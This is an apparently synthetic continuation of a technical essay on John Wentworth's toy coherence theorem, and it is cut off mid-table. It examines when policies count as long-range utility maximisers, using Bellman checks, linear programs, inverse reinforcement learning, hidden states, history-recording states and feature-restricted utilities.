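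Wentworth's reply to keith_wynroe starts from the world being optimised instead of the agent. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), he treats optimisation as pushing the world into a small set of states from a large number of starting points. He makes this precise with a code that gives some states short descriptions and others long ones. To optimise the world is to reduce the expected length of its description. Any utility u yields such a code. Build it from a probability model in which P(x) is proportional to e^(αu(x)), where α is a positive constant. The description of x then has length

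−log P(x) = constant − αu(x)

so a shorter description on average is the same thing as a higher expected utility. In the two-state process with u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0, we can choose α so that each unit of utility doubles the probability. A then has probability 2/3 and a description of about 0.6 bits, and B has probability 1/3 and about 1.6 bits.

On this account, a utility over distant outcomes describes optimisation of those outcomes without assuming anything about the agent's psychology. The toy theorem then adds the optimiser. If we vary the policy, we can ask whether a given policy is the best one for some such utility, and it may not be best for any.

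keith_wynroe replied that this must assume a restriction to some interesting set of resources, since otherwise one can redescribe any short-sighted maximiser as a long-range one. Wentworth answered that the theorem needs no notion of resources, only a notion of space and time that says what is far away. keith_wynroe then put the objection more generally. Take any system, look at its distant effects, and choose a code that gives those effects short descriptions. By this standard the system is optimising them. The theorem itself survives this objection, since *Always stay* fails for every non-trivial utility on A and B and no choice of code can rescue it. But the count of policies supports keith_wynroe's suspicion, because with ten states in easy reach of one another, all but 0.036 per cent of policies have some utility that suits them.

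The commenter localdeity had raised the same difficulty about the 2021 post. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the world, and someone dislikes a random quarter of its possible states and likes all the others equally. Even a perfect optimiser for this person leaves a world that takes 99.58 bits to describe, so it maximises a utility while hardly narrowing down the outcome.

In the June 2024 thread, two months before the toy theorem, Wentworth conceded that no classic coherence theorem shows that a powerful agent must be an expected utility maximiser in a non-trivial sense. The classic theorems assume properties that a powerful agent doesn't obviously have. He thought a better theorem would first need a mathematical definition of a powerful agent, and he sketched how the theorem might work. It would start with an agent that optimises things far away, use the 2021 result to show that the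 agent maximises a utility over those things, and then apply arguments like those in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, extended to space and uncertainty. The toy theorem covers part of the last step, since it handles distance in time but not space or uncertainty.

In the comments on the 2021 post, Thomas Kwa described the more ambitious aim of proving that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. This result would concern the system's internal structure, whereas the toy theorem concerns only behaviour. Kwa noted that Wentworth had not yet proved it, and offered $5,000 to anyone who proved it first.

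Steven Byrnes, another commenter on the toy theorem, suggested stating the worry about AI without a coherence theorem. He wrote that systems that act on preferences about the distant future are frightening, and that people can then discuss whether anyone is likely to build them. keith_wynroe thought this was a good distinction but still saw a gap, because a system can act on preferences about future states without maximising any particular resource in them.

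## How can the definition be tested under chance, error and hidden information?

The theorem on final states assumes that the result of every action is certain, that the policy makes no mistakes, and that the agent always knows which state it is in. When results depend on chance, the test uses a linear program instead of a graph. If the policy makes small mistakes, the test's equalities become bounds. Hidden information is a bigger problem, because an agent that can't see its state may pursue a goal as well as possible and still fail the test. There is also a simpler check for systems that store values and act on them.

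### Checking a table of stored values

Suppose a program plays the number game using a table of 1,100 entries, one for each number at each time from 0 to 10. On each turn it moves to the number with the highest entry for the next time. We want to know whether it plays perfectly for some final-state utility, without being told which one.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* introduces the check with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. If a program has stored 3, 5 and 11 as consecutive terms, we can tell that at least one is wrong without seeing any others. The zero-reward Bellman equation allows the same kind of check in the number game. For example, the entry for 23 at t = 5 must equal the largest of the entries for 23, 25, 22 and 70 at t = 6. There are 1,000 such equations, one for each number on each turn, and none involves more than five entries. If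 they all hold, the table is the value function for the utility in its last column, and a program that follows it plays perfectly for that utility.

The same 1,000 equations apply whether the player wants to finish on 99 or on a prime number, because the goal enters only at t = 10.

In the correct table for a player who wants the highest possible number, changing the entry for 23 at t = 8 from 76 to 90 introduces an error that makes four equations fail: the one for 23 at t = 8, and those for 21, 23 and 24 at t = 7, whose correct values are 80, 82 and 76. The equation for 46 at t = 7 still holds, even though 46 also leads to 23, because another route gives 46 a value of 92. A player who holds 23 at t = 7 and follows the altered table stays there instead of moving to 25, and finishes on 76 instead of 82.

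The check also works on part of a process. Suppose the game pays a bonus to anyone who holds an even number at t = 4. The hundred equations for t = 4 then need an extra term, but the other nine hundred don't change. Similarly, if rewards occur only in certain states, the zero-reward equation still holds in all the others. Within a reward-free region, values depend on the rewards outside it only through the values at its edge. (If the agent discounts later rewards, the right-hand side also needs the factor γ.) Wentworth and Lorell told a commenter that their theorem extends in this way to processes with sparse rewards, if there is plenty of empty space between the rewards.

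### Why failing the check is not conclusive

A system can maximise a utility over final states even if its stored values fail these equations, contrary to the claim in Wentworth's post. Suppose every entry at t = 9 in the correct table is doubled. A player who holds 23 at t = 8 used to compare 70, 76, 24 and 72, and now compares 140, 152, 48 and 144. The best move is still to 25. All two hundred equations that involve t = 9 now fail, but no move changes, so the program still plays perfectly.

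Multiplying all the values at a given time by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes which action has the highest expected value. When each action's result is certain, neither does any other change that keeps the values in the same order. When results depend on chance, such a change can make a different action best. For example, a sure 6 beats an even chance of 0 or 10, which is worth 5 on average, but after squaring every value, the sure option is worth 36 and the gamble is worth 50 on average.

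An isolated error may do no damage. Lowering the entry for 23 at t = 8 from 76 to 60, instead of raising it to 90, makes the equation for that entry fail. But every number that leads to 23 also leads to another option at least as good, so a player who follows the table loses nothing.

If the program passes the check, its moves are therefore optimal for some final-state utility, though possibly a trivial one. If it fails, the stored numbers aren't the value function of any such utility, but the moves may still be optimal for one. To test whether the behaviour is directed at a distant goal, we have to check whether any table of values satisfies the equations and agrees with the policy's choices. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* also raises this question, but leaves out chance and approximation.

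### Testing a policy when outcomes are random

Fix a policy π. Let p(x | s, t) be the probability that an agent which follows π from state s at time t finishes in x. Let q(x | s, a, t) be the probability that it finishes in x if it takes action a once and then follows π:

q(x | s, a, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(x | s′, t+1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. No single deviation from π helps, for a final-state utility u, if

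Σ [p(x | s, t) − q(x | s, a, t)] · u(x) ≥ 0 for every s, a and t,

where this sum runs over the final states x. The policy and the transition rules determine every p and q, so the only unknowns are the utilities u(x), and each inequality is linear in them. A version of the number game with random results would have 4,000 inequalities in 100 unknowns.

An agent might deviate many times, but it is enough to check single deviations, by the same backward argument that justifies the Bellman equation.

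Setting every u(x) to the same number always satisfies the inequalities, so we need a way to exclude trivial solutions. Call the left-hand side of each inequality its margin, which is the amount that the deviation loses. If every margin is zero, all actions are equally good everywhere and the utility is trivial. If some margin is positive, that action is a mistake and the utility is non-trivial. This gives a linear program:

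- maximise the sum of all the margins;
- keep every margin at or above zero;
- keep every u(x) between 0 and 1.

We can rescale any utility to meet the last condition without changing which policies are optimal. The policy is a long-range maximiser exactly when the maximum is greater than zero.

For example, suppose that three counters each offer a choice between one snack (a cookie, pizza or carrot) for certain and a coin toss between the other two. An agent starts at one counter, makes a single choice, and always takes the sure snack.

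| Counter | Sure snack | Coin toss between | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | cookie | pizza, carrot | u(cookie) ≥ ½u(pizza) + ½u(carrot) |
| Second | pizza | cookie, carrot | u(pizza) ≥ ½u(cookie) + ½u(carrot) |
| Third | carrot | cookie, pizza | u(carrot) ≥ ½u(cookie) + ½u(pizza) |

The three margins add up to zero whatever the utilities are, so the maximum is zero and the policy fails. This makes sense, since the least valuable snack can be worth at least the average of the other two only if all three are worth the same. Without the third counter, the maximum is 1, and the agent passes with a utility of 1 for the cookie and the pizza and 0 for the carrot.

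When outcomes depend on chance, an agent's choices can also reveal how strong its preferences are. Suppose an agent prefers a 90 per cent chance of a cookie (and otherwise a carrot) to a guaranteed pizza, but prefers the pizza to a 10 per cent chance of a cookie (and otherwise a carrot). Any non-trivial utility that fits these choices must place the cookie above the carrot, and the pizza between 10 and 90 per cent of the way up from carrot to cookie. Such a utility needs at least three values, whereas in a deterministic process any policy that passes the test fits some utility with only two, 0 and 1.

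### The same inequalities in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to recover a reward from observed behaviour, have used inequalities like these since Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ng and Russell described the set of all near rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, restate the condition for an endless process with discount factor γ:

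R_π − R_a + γ(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R_π ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here T_π is the table of transition probabilities under π, and T_a is the table for taking action a in every state. R_π and R_a list the rewards in each state for π's action and for a, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals the series I + γT_π + γ²T_π² + …, so (I − γT_π)⁻¹R_π is the value of following π from each state. The inequality compares π's action with a by adding each action's immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state.

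With a final-state utility and a stationary policy, the condition becomes

(T_π − T_a) T_πᵏ u ≥ 0 for every action a and every k from 0 to T−1,

where k is the number of steps left after the current one. There is no reward term and no series to add up. The discounted condition combines all delays into one inequality for each state and action, so a gain at one delay can make up for a loss at another. The final-state condition has a separate inequality for each number of remaining steps, and a policy must satisfy them all with the same u.

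*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats processes with a fixed number of steps, which makes the connection more direct. A near reward makes π optimal exactly when it can be built by recovering a reward from an arbitrary value function and subtracting a penalty of zero or more for each action π doesn't take. (The printed lemma mistakenly adds the expected later value instead of subtracting it.) If the reward is zero before the last step, π's actions must satisfy the zero-reward Bellman equation, and no other action may do better. Testing for a distant goal therefore means examining the part of this set where the near reward is zero, which sometimes contains only trivial utilities.

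Both fields have to deal with trivial solutions, but for different reasons. A reward of zero makes every policy optimal, so it solves every inverse reinforcement learning problem, as do infinitely many other rewards. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward that best separates the observed policy from others. In Choi and Kim's version, the linear program maximises the sum of the margins, minus a penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. This program is nearly the same as the one for final-state utilities, but Choi and Kim use it to choose one reward from many, whereas here we only need to know whether the maximum is positive.

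The linear program is practical when the process is small and we know its transition rules and the whole policy. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) argues that nobody can efficiently estimate the full set of rewards that fit an expert's behaviour when the state space is large, even if the process has a linear structure. The result concerns near rewards, but it suggests that the final-state test won't scale easily to large processes either.

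### Policies that are nearly optimal

Real agents make mistakes, so a test that an agent can fail through one mistake isn't much use. Wentworth guessed in April 2024 that his arguments would still hold approximately, and in August he and Lorell sketched how. A policy is ε-optimal for u if, from every state and time, its expected utility is within ε of the best obtainable.

In a deterministic process, an arrow from x to y in the revealed-preference graph used to mean that u(x) ≥ u(y). For an ε-optimal policy it means that u(y) ≤ u(x) + ε, because the policy ends in x when y was available and can lose at most ε by doing so. If the policy also ends in y when x was available, the two inequalities together give

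|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ ε.

So a reversal no longer forces two final states to have equal utility, but it still keeps them within ε of each other.

Cycles give a weaker bound. Suppose the arrows form a cycle from x₁ through x₂, …, x_m and back to x₁. Utility can rise by at most ε along each arrow. Each state can be reached from any other in at most m−1 arrows, so the utilities of any two states on the cycle differ by at most (m−1)ε.

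This bound is the best possible, as shown by the agent that chooses the cookie over the pizza, the pizza over the carrot, and the carrot over the cookie. If the cookie has a utility of 0, the pizza ε and the carrot 2ε, the agent loses ε at each of the first two counters and chooses correctly at the third. It is therefore ε-optimal, although the best and worst snacks differ by 2ε.

These bounds mean little until we fix the scale of the utility. *Always stay* loses 1 by staying in B if u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0, but only 0.01 if u(A) = 0.01. We could make any policy ε-optimal by shrinking the utility enough. A sensible convention is to scale the utility so that 1 is the largest difference in utility between any two final states that are ever available together. *Always stay* then loses at least 1 from one of its two starting states, which is as bad as possible. The agent with the three snacks can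 lose as little as one half. An agent that goes round a cycle of 101 final states, and only ever chooses between neighbours on the cycle, can lose as little as 0.01 if the choice that closes the cycle is correct. Long cycles are therefore much weaker evidence against a distant goal than reversals are.

It also matters whether the error is measured per decision or in total. Even if no single deviation would gain more than δ, the whole policy can fall short by as much as Tδ, because the losses may add up. A player who wastes at most one point per turn in the number game can waste ten by the end.

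With random outcomes, ε-optimality still leads to linear conditions, if we add a table of values v to the unknowns:

v(s, T) = u(s)

v(s, t) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′, t+1) for every action a

v(s, t) − Σ p(x | s, t) · u(x) ≤ ε

The second line makes v at least as large as the true value function, so the third line guarantees that π loses at most ε. Conversely, if π is ε-optimal, the true value function satisfies all three lines.

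Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use conditions of this kind for discounted near rewards. They consider several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on how far it falls short of the optimum, and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and is certain to shrink it if the new demonstrator spends enough time on actions that no earlier one tried and its limit is small enough. We could combine final-state inequalities in the same way if we had reason to think that several imperfect agents shared a distant goal.

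Kim and colleagues fix the scale by making the rewards add up to 1. They also find that the constraints alone don't exclude a constant reward, so they need further steps to remove it. Their test differs in averaging the loss over a given distribution of starting states. This matters for the definition of a long-range maximiser because a policy can behave badly in states it rarely reaches and still stay within the limit. For example, *always stay* would pass their kind of test for u(A) = 1 if the process always started in A.

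### When the agent can't see the state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation whose probabilities depend on the state, but doesn't see the state itself. For example, a thermometer reading is an observation, and the true temperature is part of the state. Wentworth and Lorell write that partial observability "completely destroys the proof" of their theorem, because a value function over earlier states no longer makes sense. An agent can't choose the best action for each state if it can't tell the states apart.

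The old test can wrongly reject a policy when states are hidden. Suppose an agent in the two-state process sees nothing, but knows it has a 90 per cent chance of starting in A and wants to finish there. Staying put succeeds with probability 0.9, and no other plan does better, so the agent always stays. An observer who can see the states would identify this policy as *Always stay*, which fits no non-trivial utility, even though it is optimal for u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0 given what the agent knows.

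A policy can also pass a check of single deviations when it shouldn't. Suppose an agent goes through a left or a right door into one of two rooms that look the same, forgets which door it used, and then presses button 1 or button 2.

| Door | Button 1 | Button 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | silver | nothing |
| Right | nothing | gold |

Let silver have utility 1, gold 2 and nothing 0. The policy "left, then button 1" gets silver. Changing only the door or only the button gets nothing, so no single deviation helps, but "right, then button 2" gets gold. If the agent could see which room it was in, its policy would include a separate choice of button for the right-hand room, and the test would detect the mistake.

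van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, explain the general problem for a fixed number of steps and a payoff at the end. What an observation tells the agent about the state depends on how likely each state was beforehand, and this depends on the agent's earlier choices. Changing the policy at one step therefore changes which action is best at others. Their algorithm improves one step at a time and never makes the expected result worse, but it stops once no change at a single step helps. As with the two rooms, the policy it stops at may not be the best one.

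The usual remedy is to give the agent memory and replace the hidden state with a belief, which is a probability for each state given everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

where the sum runs over the previous states s, and O(z | s′, a) is the probability of observing z on arriving in s′. A belief contains all the information from the past that is useful for predicting the future, so a POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) gives the Bellman equation for this process. Without near rewards it reads

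V(b, T) = Σ b(s) · u(s)

V(b, t) = max over a of Σ P(z | b, a) · V(b′, t+1), for t < T

where the second sum runs over the possible observations z, and b′ is the belief that follows a and z. The first line keeps the goal in the world outside the agent. If we allowed any utility over final beliefs, we could say that an agent wanted to end up certain of where it was, whether that was A or B.

In the two-room example, an agent needs only one bit of memory to remember its door and so know which room it is in. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) notes that we can model any finite memory by adding it to the system's state. The agent could also store the information in the world, for example by marking the door. The mark has no value at the end, but it helps the agent get the gold. Wentworth and Lorell mention this use of the state as one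 of the new possibilities in a POMDP.

If we know the starting probabilities, the transition rules and the observation probabilities, we can calculate the agent's beliefs after every history of actions and observations. The inequalities are then linear in u again, with one set for each history. The number of histories makes this test difficult. With four actions and two possible observations per turn, an agent about to make the last of ten decisions could have had any of 134 million histories.

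In an endless process even this isn't possible, since there are infinitely many beliefs and policies to compare. Choi and Kim avoid this by describing the expert's policy as a finite-state controller, a small diagram in which each node gives an action and each observation leads to another node. They compare it only with controllers that deviate once, and only at a sample of the beliefs that the expert reaches. For a controller with two nodes, two actions and two observations, this means 16 alternatives. Using a classical theorem about POMDPs, they need to check only 4 new nodes. They point out that passing the comparison with single deviations is necessary but not sufficient, so a reward may pass even though the expert's policy isn't optimal for it.

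All this assumes that the agent's beliefs are the ones Bayes' rule gives from the true probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell would like a theorem that works out the agent's probabilities from its behaviour, together with its values. The blind agent in the two-state process shows why this is hard. If it thinks that it is in A with probability b, then with one step left it is right to stay exactly when

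(2b − 1) · (u(A) − u(B)) ≥ 0.

Both b and u are now unknown, and because the inequality multiplies them together, a linear program can't solve for both at once. An agent that stays may want A and think it is probably in A, or want B and think it is probably in B, and we can't tell which from its choice to stay. We would need to see how it responds to evidence, such as a glimpse of its surroundings that makes it move.

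A general theory would have to identify which value functions are possible when the state is hidden. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the geometry of these functions as largely unexplored, although researchers have worked out the geometry for ordinary MDPs in some detail.

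## When does every policy count as a long-range maximiser?

Every policy counts as a long-range maximiser when its choices have no opportunity to contradict each other. *Always stay* fails because it chooses A over B from one state and B over A from the other. A conflict like this requires merging paths, which are different routes through the process that lead to the same later state. If the routes never merge, or if we look at only one of them, the definition excludes nothing. (At least one choice must still affect the final state, since otherwise every utility is trivial.)

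### Judging a single run

Suppose that transitions are deterministic, the process always starts in the same state, and we judge only the path the agent takes. Every policy is then optimal from the start for a utility function that assigns 1 to the final state the policy reaches and 0 to every other final state. For example, a player of the number game who starts at 23 and subtracts 1 on all ten turns finishes on 13, which is optimal if 13 has utility 1 and every other final number has utility 0. The policy is also optimal from every later point on that path, because each one leads to 13 as well.

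The definition avoids this by asking for a policy that is optimal from every state. An agent can meet this requirement for any final-state utility. Osogami and Morimura note that when the aim is to minimise expected total cost, the optimal policy doesn't depend on where the agent starts. A final-state utility is a cost of this kind that is zero until the last step, so one policy is best from all states. Osogami and Morimura add that under some other objectives and constraints, the best policy does depend on the starting state. For example, an agent with a limit on its total risk, counted from the start, could fail our test without making a mistake.

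A weaker requirement is often enough, namely that the policy be optimal from every state the agent could reach from its start, including states it would reach only by departing from the policy. Suppose A is the only starting state in the two-state process. With one step to go, *Always stay* meets this requirement because the agent never has to choose in B. With two or more steps, it fails because a departure can take the agent to B with at least one step left, where staying is not optimal. So having a single starting state makes every policy count as a maximiser only if we also ignore what the agent would do after departing from its policy.

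When outcomes depend on chance, even a single start excludes some policies. Let p be the probability distribution over final states that the policy produces from the start, and let K be the set of distributions that all possible policies can produce, including randomised ones. The policy is optimal for u when

Σ p(x) · u(x) ≥ Σ q(x) · u(x) for every q in K.

K is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, because an agent can toss a coin to decide which of two policies to follow. Expected utility is linear in the distribution, so it reaches its maximum only on the boundary of K, unless the utility is trivial, with the same expected value everywhere in K. A policy whose distribution lies inside K is therefore optimal only for trivial utilities. Any policy whose distribution lies on the boundary is optimal for some non-trivial utility.

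For example, suppose a counter offers five options: a cookie for certain, a pizza for certain, a carrot for certain, a coin toss between the cookie and the pizza, and a draw that gives each snack with probability one third. K is a triangle whose corners are the three certain options.

| Choice | Place in the triangle | Utilities that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sure cookie | corner | for example 1 for the cookie, 0 for the others |
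| Coin toss | middle of a side | for example 1 for the cookie and the pizza, 0 for the carrot |
| Draw among all three | centre | only equal utilities |

With deterministic transitions, a policy that doesn't randomise reaches one final state with certainty, which puts it at a corner of the set of probability distributions over final states. Every such policy therefore counts as a long-range maximiser when judged from a single starting state.

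### Paths that branch and never rejoin

Steven Byrnes pointed out in the discussion of the toy theorem that the theorem becomes trivial if the process always starts in the same place and its graph is a tree or a forest (several trees side by side, one for each starting state). Only one path leads to each state in such a graph, so an observer can explain any path as the way to its final state. Wentworth agreed that this was technically correct.

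Byrnes's argument covers only the path the agent takes. Dylan Xu sketched a stronger result about whole policies, which is that in a deterministic forest, every policy satisfies the zero-reward Bellman equation for some values. The proof is short if we value each final state by how early the policy commits to it.

Take any deterministic policy π. For each final state x, let c(x) be the earliest time from which every move on the path to x is the move that π would make. If even the last move on that path departs from π, then c(x) = T. Set

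u(x) = T − c(x).

Suppose the agent is in state s at time t. If it follows π from then on, it ends in some x with c(x) ≤ t, so its utility is at least T − t. If it makes a different move at time t or later, it ends in some y with c(y) > t, so its utility is less than T − t. Therefore, from every state, following π is strictly better than departing from it.

The proof requires a tree because c(x) must be a single number. If two paths led to x, one might follow π throughout while the other departed from it on the last move.

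Here is the utility for a tree with two left-or-right choices. The policy goes right on the first move. On the second move, it goes left if it is on the right, and right if it is on the left.

| Path to the final state | c(x) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| right, left | 0 | 2 |
| left, right | 1 | 1 |
| left, left | 2 | 0 |
| right, right | 2 | 0 |

The policy earns 2 from the start. If something puts the agent on the left-hand branch, the policy earns 1, which is the most any policy can earn from there.

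Xu suspected that the result also holds when outcomes depend on chance. It does if the agent's action can be identified from each new state, because c(x) then still has a single value and the same proof works. Otherwise the result can fail. For example, the snack counter's state graph is a tree with one decision, but different actions can lead to the same snack. An agent that chooses the draw among all three snacks is therefore consistent only with equal utilities for the snacks.

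Xu's example is a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, there is only one way to get from a text to a longer text that begins with it. The process is then a deterministic forest, and Xu concluded that any language model is coherent, a result he found unsatisfying.

The conclusion holds for a model that always picks the same token after a given text. Many models instead choose at random and give every token some chance. Such a model can be exactly optimal only if all the available tokens are equally good after every text, which makes the utility trivial. The exact test therefore accepts every model that always picks the same token after a given text and rejects every model that gives all tokens some chance, regardless of what the model writes.

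### When the state records the past

A modeller can turn any process into a tree by recording the full past in the state. A commenter on the toy theorem worked through an example in which a visitor starts at the front door or the side door and can go from either to prize room A or prize room B. Going straight leads from the front door to A and from the side door to B.

If the final state is only the room, a visitor who always goes straight on chooses A over B from one door and B over A from the other. For both choices to maximise utility, the two rooms must have equal utility, so the policy does not qualify as a long-range maximiser. If the final state also records the door, we can give room A a utility of 2 and room B a utility of 1, and add 3 for going straight on.

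| Final state | Value of the room | Value with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Room A, by the front door | 2 | 5 |
| Room B, by the front door | 1 | 1 |
| Room A, by the side door | 2 | 2 |
| Room B, by the side door | 1 | 4 |

Going straight on is now best from both doors. "Room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are separate final states, so the visitor never faces the same choice twice. Of the four possible policies, two count as long-range maximisers when the final state includes only the room, and all four do when it also includes the door. Wentworth confirmed the commenter's reading that the theorem rules out policies only where paths merge, and that paths never merge if states contain their own history.

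If the state records only part of the history, the definition can still exclude some policies. The same commenter asked about a utility that depends on the state at one intermediate time as well as on the final state, which a modeller can handle by copying the intermediate state into all later ones. Doing this in the two-state process, at some time after the start, creates two copies of the process from then on, one for each recorded state. If at least two steps remain, *Always stay* still doesn't count as a long-range maximiser. Within each copy, the agent ends in A from A and in B from B, so those two endings must have equal utility. Just before the record is fixed, the agent can still enter either copy, and its choices at that point require the two copies to have equal utility as well.

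Real agents carry a record in their memories, as Ngo's traveller does. Ngo explains in a footnote to *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* why a modeller can't simply delete memory from the state. Someone may leave a good place for a bad one and come back, just to learn something. If the state omits what they learned, the trip looks like a pointless circle.

### Does physics keep a complete record?

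The laws of physics seem to make the problem unavoidable. Quantum mechanics is unitary, so the complete state of a closed system determines its earlier states as well as its later ones. Two different pasts therefore can't lead to exactly the same present, and in principle the state of the world in 2050 contains a trace of everything anyone does before then.

Reversibility alone doesn't prevent paths from merging. In the two-state process, staying and moving are both reversible, because the agent's action and current state together determine its previous state. But staying in A and moving from B both lead to A. The objection also depends on the agent being part of the physical world, so that its choice leaves traces in its body and the surrounding air.

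Byrnes himself acknowledged that a preference never to use one's little finger is equivalent to some enormously complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. He considered this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, many different courses of events lead to the same endpoint. For example, someone who cares only about what a history ledger shows on that date can do whatever they like for 25 years and then hack into the ledger and change it.

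If nobody could ever alter the ledger, Byrnes would stop calling this a preference about the distant future and instead call it a way of building an agent with preferences about its whole trajectory. A practical check for any record in the final state is therefore whether the agent can still change it later. If the agent can, different pasts can lead to the same record, and the agent's choices can conflict again.

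Wentworth replied that the toy theorem assumes an agent that observes the entire state, but no real agent observes the microscopic state of the world. A proper treatment would need a partially observable process. Another commenter said that paths merge in any map, or description, of the world that an agent could use, even if they never merge in the world itself.

I don't think Wentworth's reply is enough. Hiding the microscopic state from the agent restricts its policy, but not the utility that an observer assigns to that state. The observer can still give 1 to every microscopic state that carries the traces of π's actions and 0 to the rest, and π is optimal for that utility, whatever π is. Byrnes's reply is stronger because "as far as anyone can measure" can also limit what the utility depends on. In a footnote, Ngo restricts himself to large-scale phenomena. He argues that predictions about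 advanced AI shouldn't depend on such fine details of physics, and that if they did, preferences over states would have all the problems of preferences over trajectories.

### Utilities that depend only on chosen features

The formal remedy is to keep the full state but limit what the utility can depend on. Let φ be a function that gives each final state a description, such as "room A", and leaves out everything else. We then allow only utilities of the form

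u(x) = w(φ(x)),

where w assigns a number to each description. Final states with the same description must have the same utility.

We draw the revealed-preference graph for the full final states as before, then merge all final states with the same description into a single point, keeping only the arrows between different points. The policy is a long-range maximiser with respect to φ exactly when the merged graph has an arrow from some point X to some point Y but no path from Y back to X.

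The earlier proof still works if we replace final states with their descriptions. When outcomes are random, we add the equation u(x) = u(y) to the linear program for every pair of final states x and y that share a description.

The visitor's four policies give different results for different choices of φ.

| Policy | φ gives room and door | φ gives the room | φ gives whether the visitor went straight on |
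|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight on | passes | fails | passes |
| Never straight on | passes | fails | passes |
| Always room A | passes | passes | fails |
| Always room B | passes | passes | fails |

If φ records only the starting door, all four fail, because the visitor can't affect which door they started from. Making the description less detailed can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse, since any utility that can be calculated from the less detailed description can also be calculated from the more detailed one.

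The remedy also rules out some policies in trees. In the tree with two left-or-right choices, suppose φ records only the last move, and the policy ends with a right turn on the left-hand branch and a left turn on the right-hand branch. The two descriptions must then have equal utility, so the policy does not count as a long-range maximiser.

This also deals with Ngo's point about memory. What the agent has learned stays in the state and can guide later choices, but has no value at the end. Similarly, a footnote to *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* suggests giving agents that learn from evidence a memory separate from the state, so that their choices can depend on all earlier states.

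### Who chooses the features?

The table of four policies shows that whether a policy counts as a maximiser can depend on the choice of φ. A visitor who always goes to room A is a maximiser if the room matters, but not if the manner of getting there matters. The theorem holds for any φ, so we can't use it to choose one.

Alex Turner gives one possible answer in *MDPs are not subjective*. He had proved results about which actions are best for most reward functions, and critics objected that the results depended on arbitrary modelling choices. One critic imagined a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, the process becomes a tree.

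Turner replied that the modeller has no such freedom. When engineers train an agent, they choose what it receives as input and which actions it can take. If what the agent sees next depends only on its current input and latest action, those choices and the dynamics of the task fix the MDP. In the game Pac-Man, for example, the state might be the game screen. Describing capture by the red ghost as an astronomical number of different states would then misrepresent the agent's input.

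This is a good answer to the unread blog, but it fixes only the states that the policy can distinguish, and a distant goal may concern things that the agent never receives as input. Turner's standard also makes the tree the correct process for Xu's language model, because the model's input is the text so far. Every model that doesn't choose at random then trivially meets the definition. To get a test that some of these models could fail, we would have to merge texts that share some feature, such as ending with the same answer to a question, and Turner's argument doesn't determine which feature to use.

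Another answer is to use the features that people care about. Ngo thought that only this could make the claim that capable agents are coherent both true and non-trivial. But he also thought that the standard coherence arguments would then no longer support the claim, because none of them rules out an agent that cares immensely about the pattern of static on a television screen. I think he is right about that, but we can still use the test to check whether a given policy is a long-range maximiser with respect to features that we name, which is a smaller but often useful claim.

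If φ describes too little, the definition excludes real goals. Ngo reports an example from Shah of a person who wants to play a great song in its entirety, and would not be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. If φ describes only the last note and the player's beliefs, no utility defined on φ can express this goal. Adding a record of the earlier notes to φ fixes this, but, as with the book that needs a reader every year, it also makes more policies count as long-range maximisers.

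Limiting the number of features isn't enough either. If the state contains a full record of the history, a single yes-or-no feature, "the agent followed π throughout", makes π optimal from every state. The observer therefore has to fix φ before looking at the policy, and for reasons that don't depend on the policy. One such reason is Byrnes's standard that someone could measure the features, though this still allows a yes-or-no feature like the one above whenever the record is easy to read.

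## What replaces the final state when the process never ends?

A final-state utility depends only on the state at the last time step. An endless process has no last step, so this utility is undefined and backward induction has no starting point. We can still assign a utility u(s) to each state, but we need another way to turn an endless sequence of states into a single number. The main candidates differ in when the utility is evaluated.

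| Criterion | When it reads off the utility | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Distant end | at a fixed time T, as T grows without limit | lim E[u(s_T)] |
| Discounting | at a random time, where each step has a chance 1 − γ of being the last | (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ E[u(s_t)] |
| Average | at a time drawn evenly from the first N steps, as N grows without limit | lim (1/N) Σ E[u(s_t)] |
| Limit utility | at the best moments that keep recurring, however late | E[lim sup u(s_t)] |

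Here s_t is the state at time t, and E is the expected value under the agent's policy. When utility takes only finitely many values, the lim sup is the highest value that occurs infinitely often.

### Moving the last step further away

The most direct approach keeps the final-state utility and lets T grow. A policy then counts as far-sighted if it is optimal for u at every sufficiently large T. This works well in the two-state process with u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0, because *Head for A* is optimal for every T.

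It fails when the process is periodic. Suppose an agent starts at a junction and can enter a red room or a blue room. After that it has no choices and alternates between the two rooms forever. The red room has utility 1 and the blue room has utility 0.

| | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

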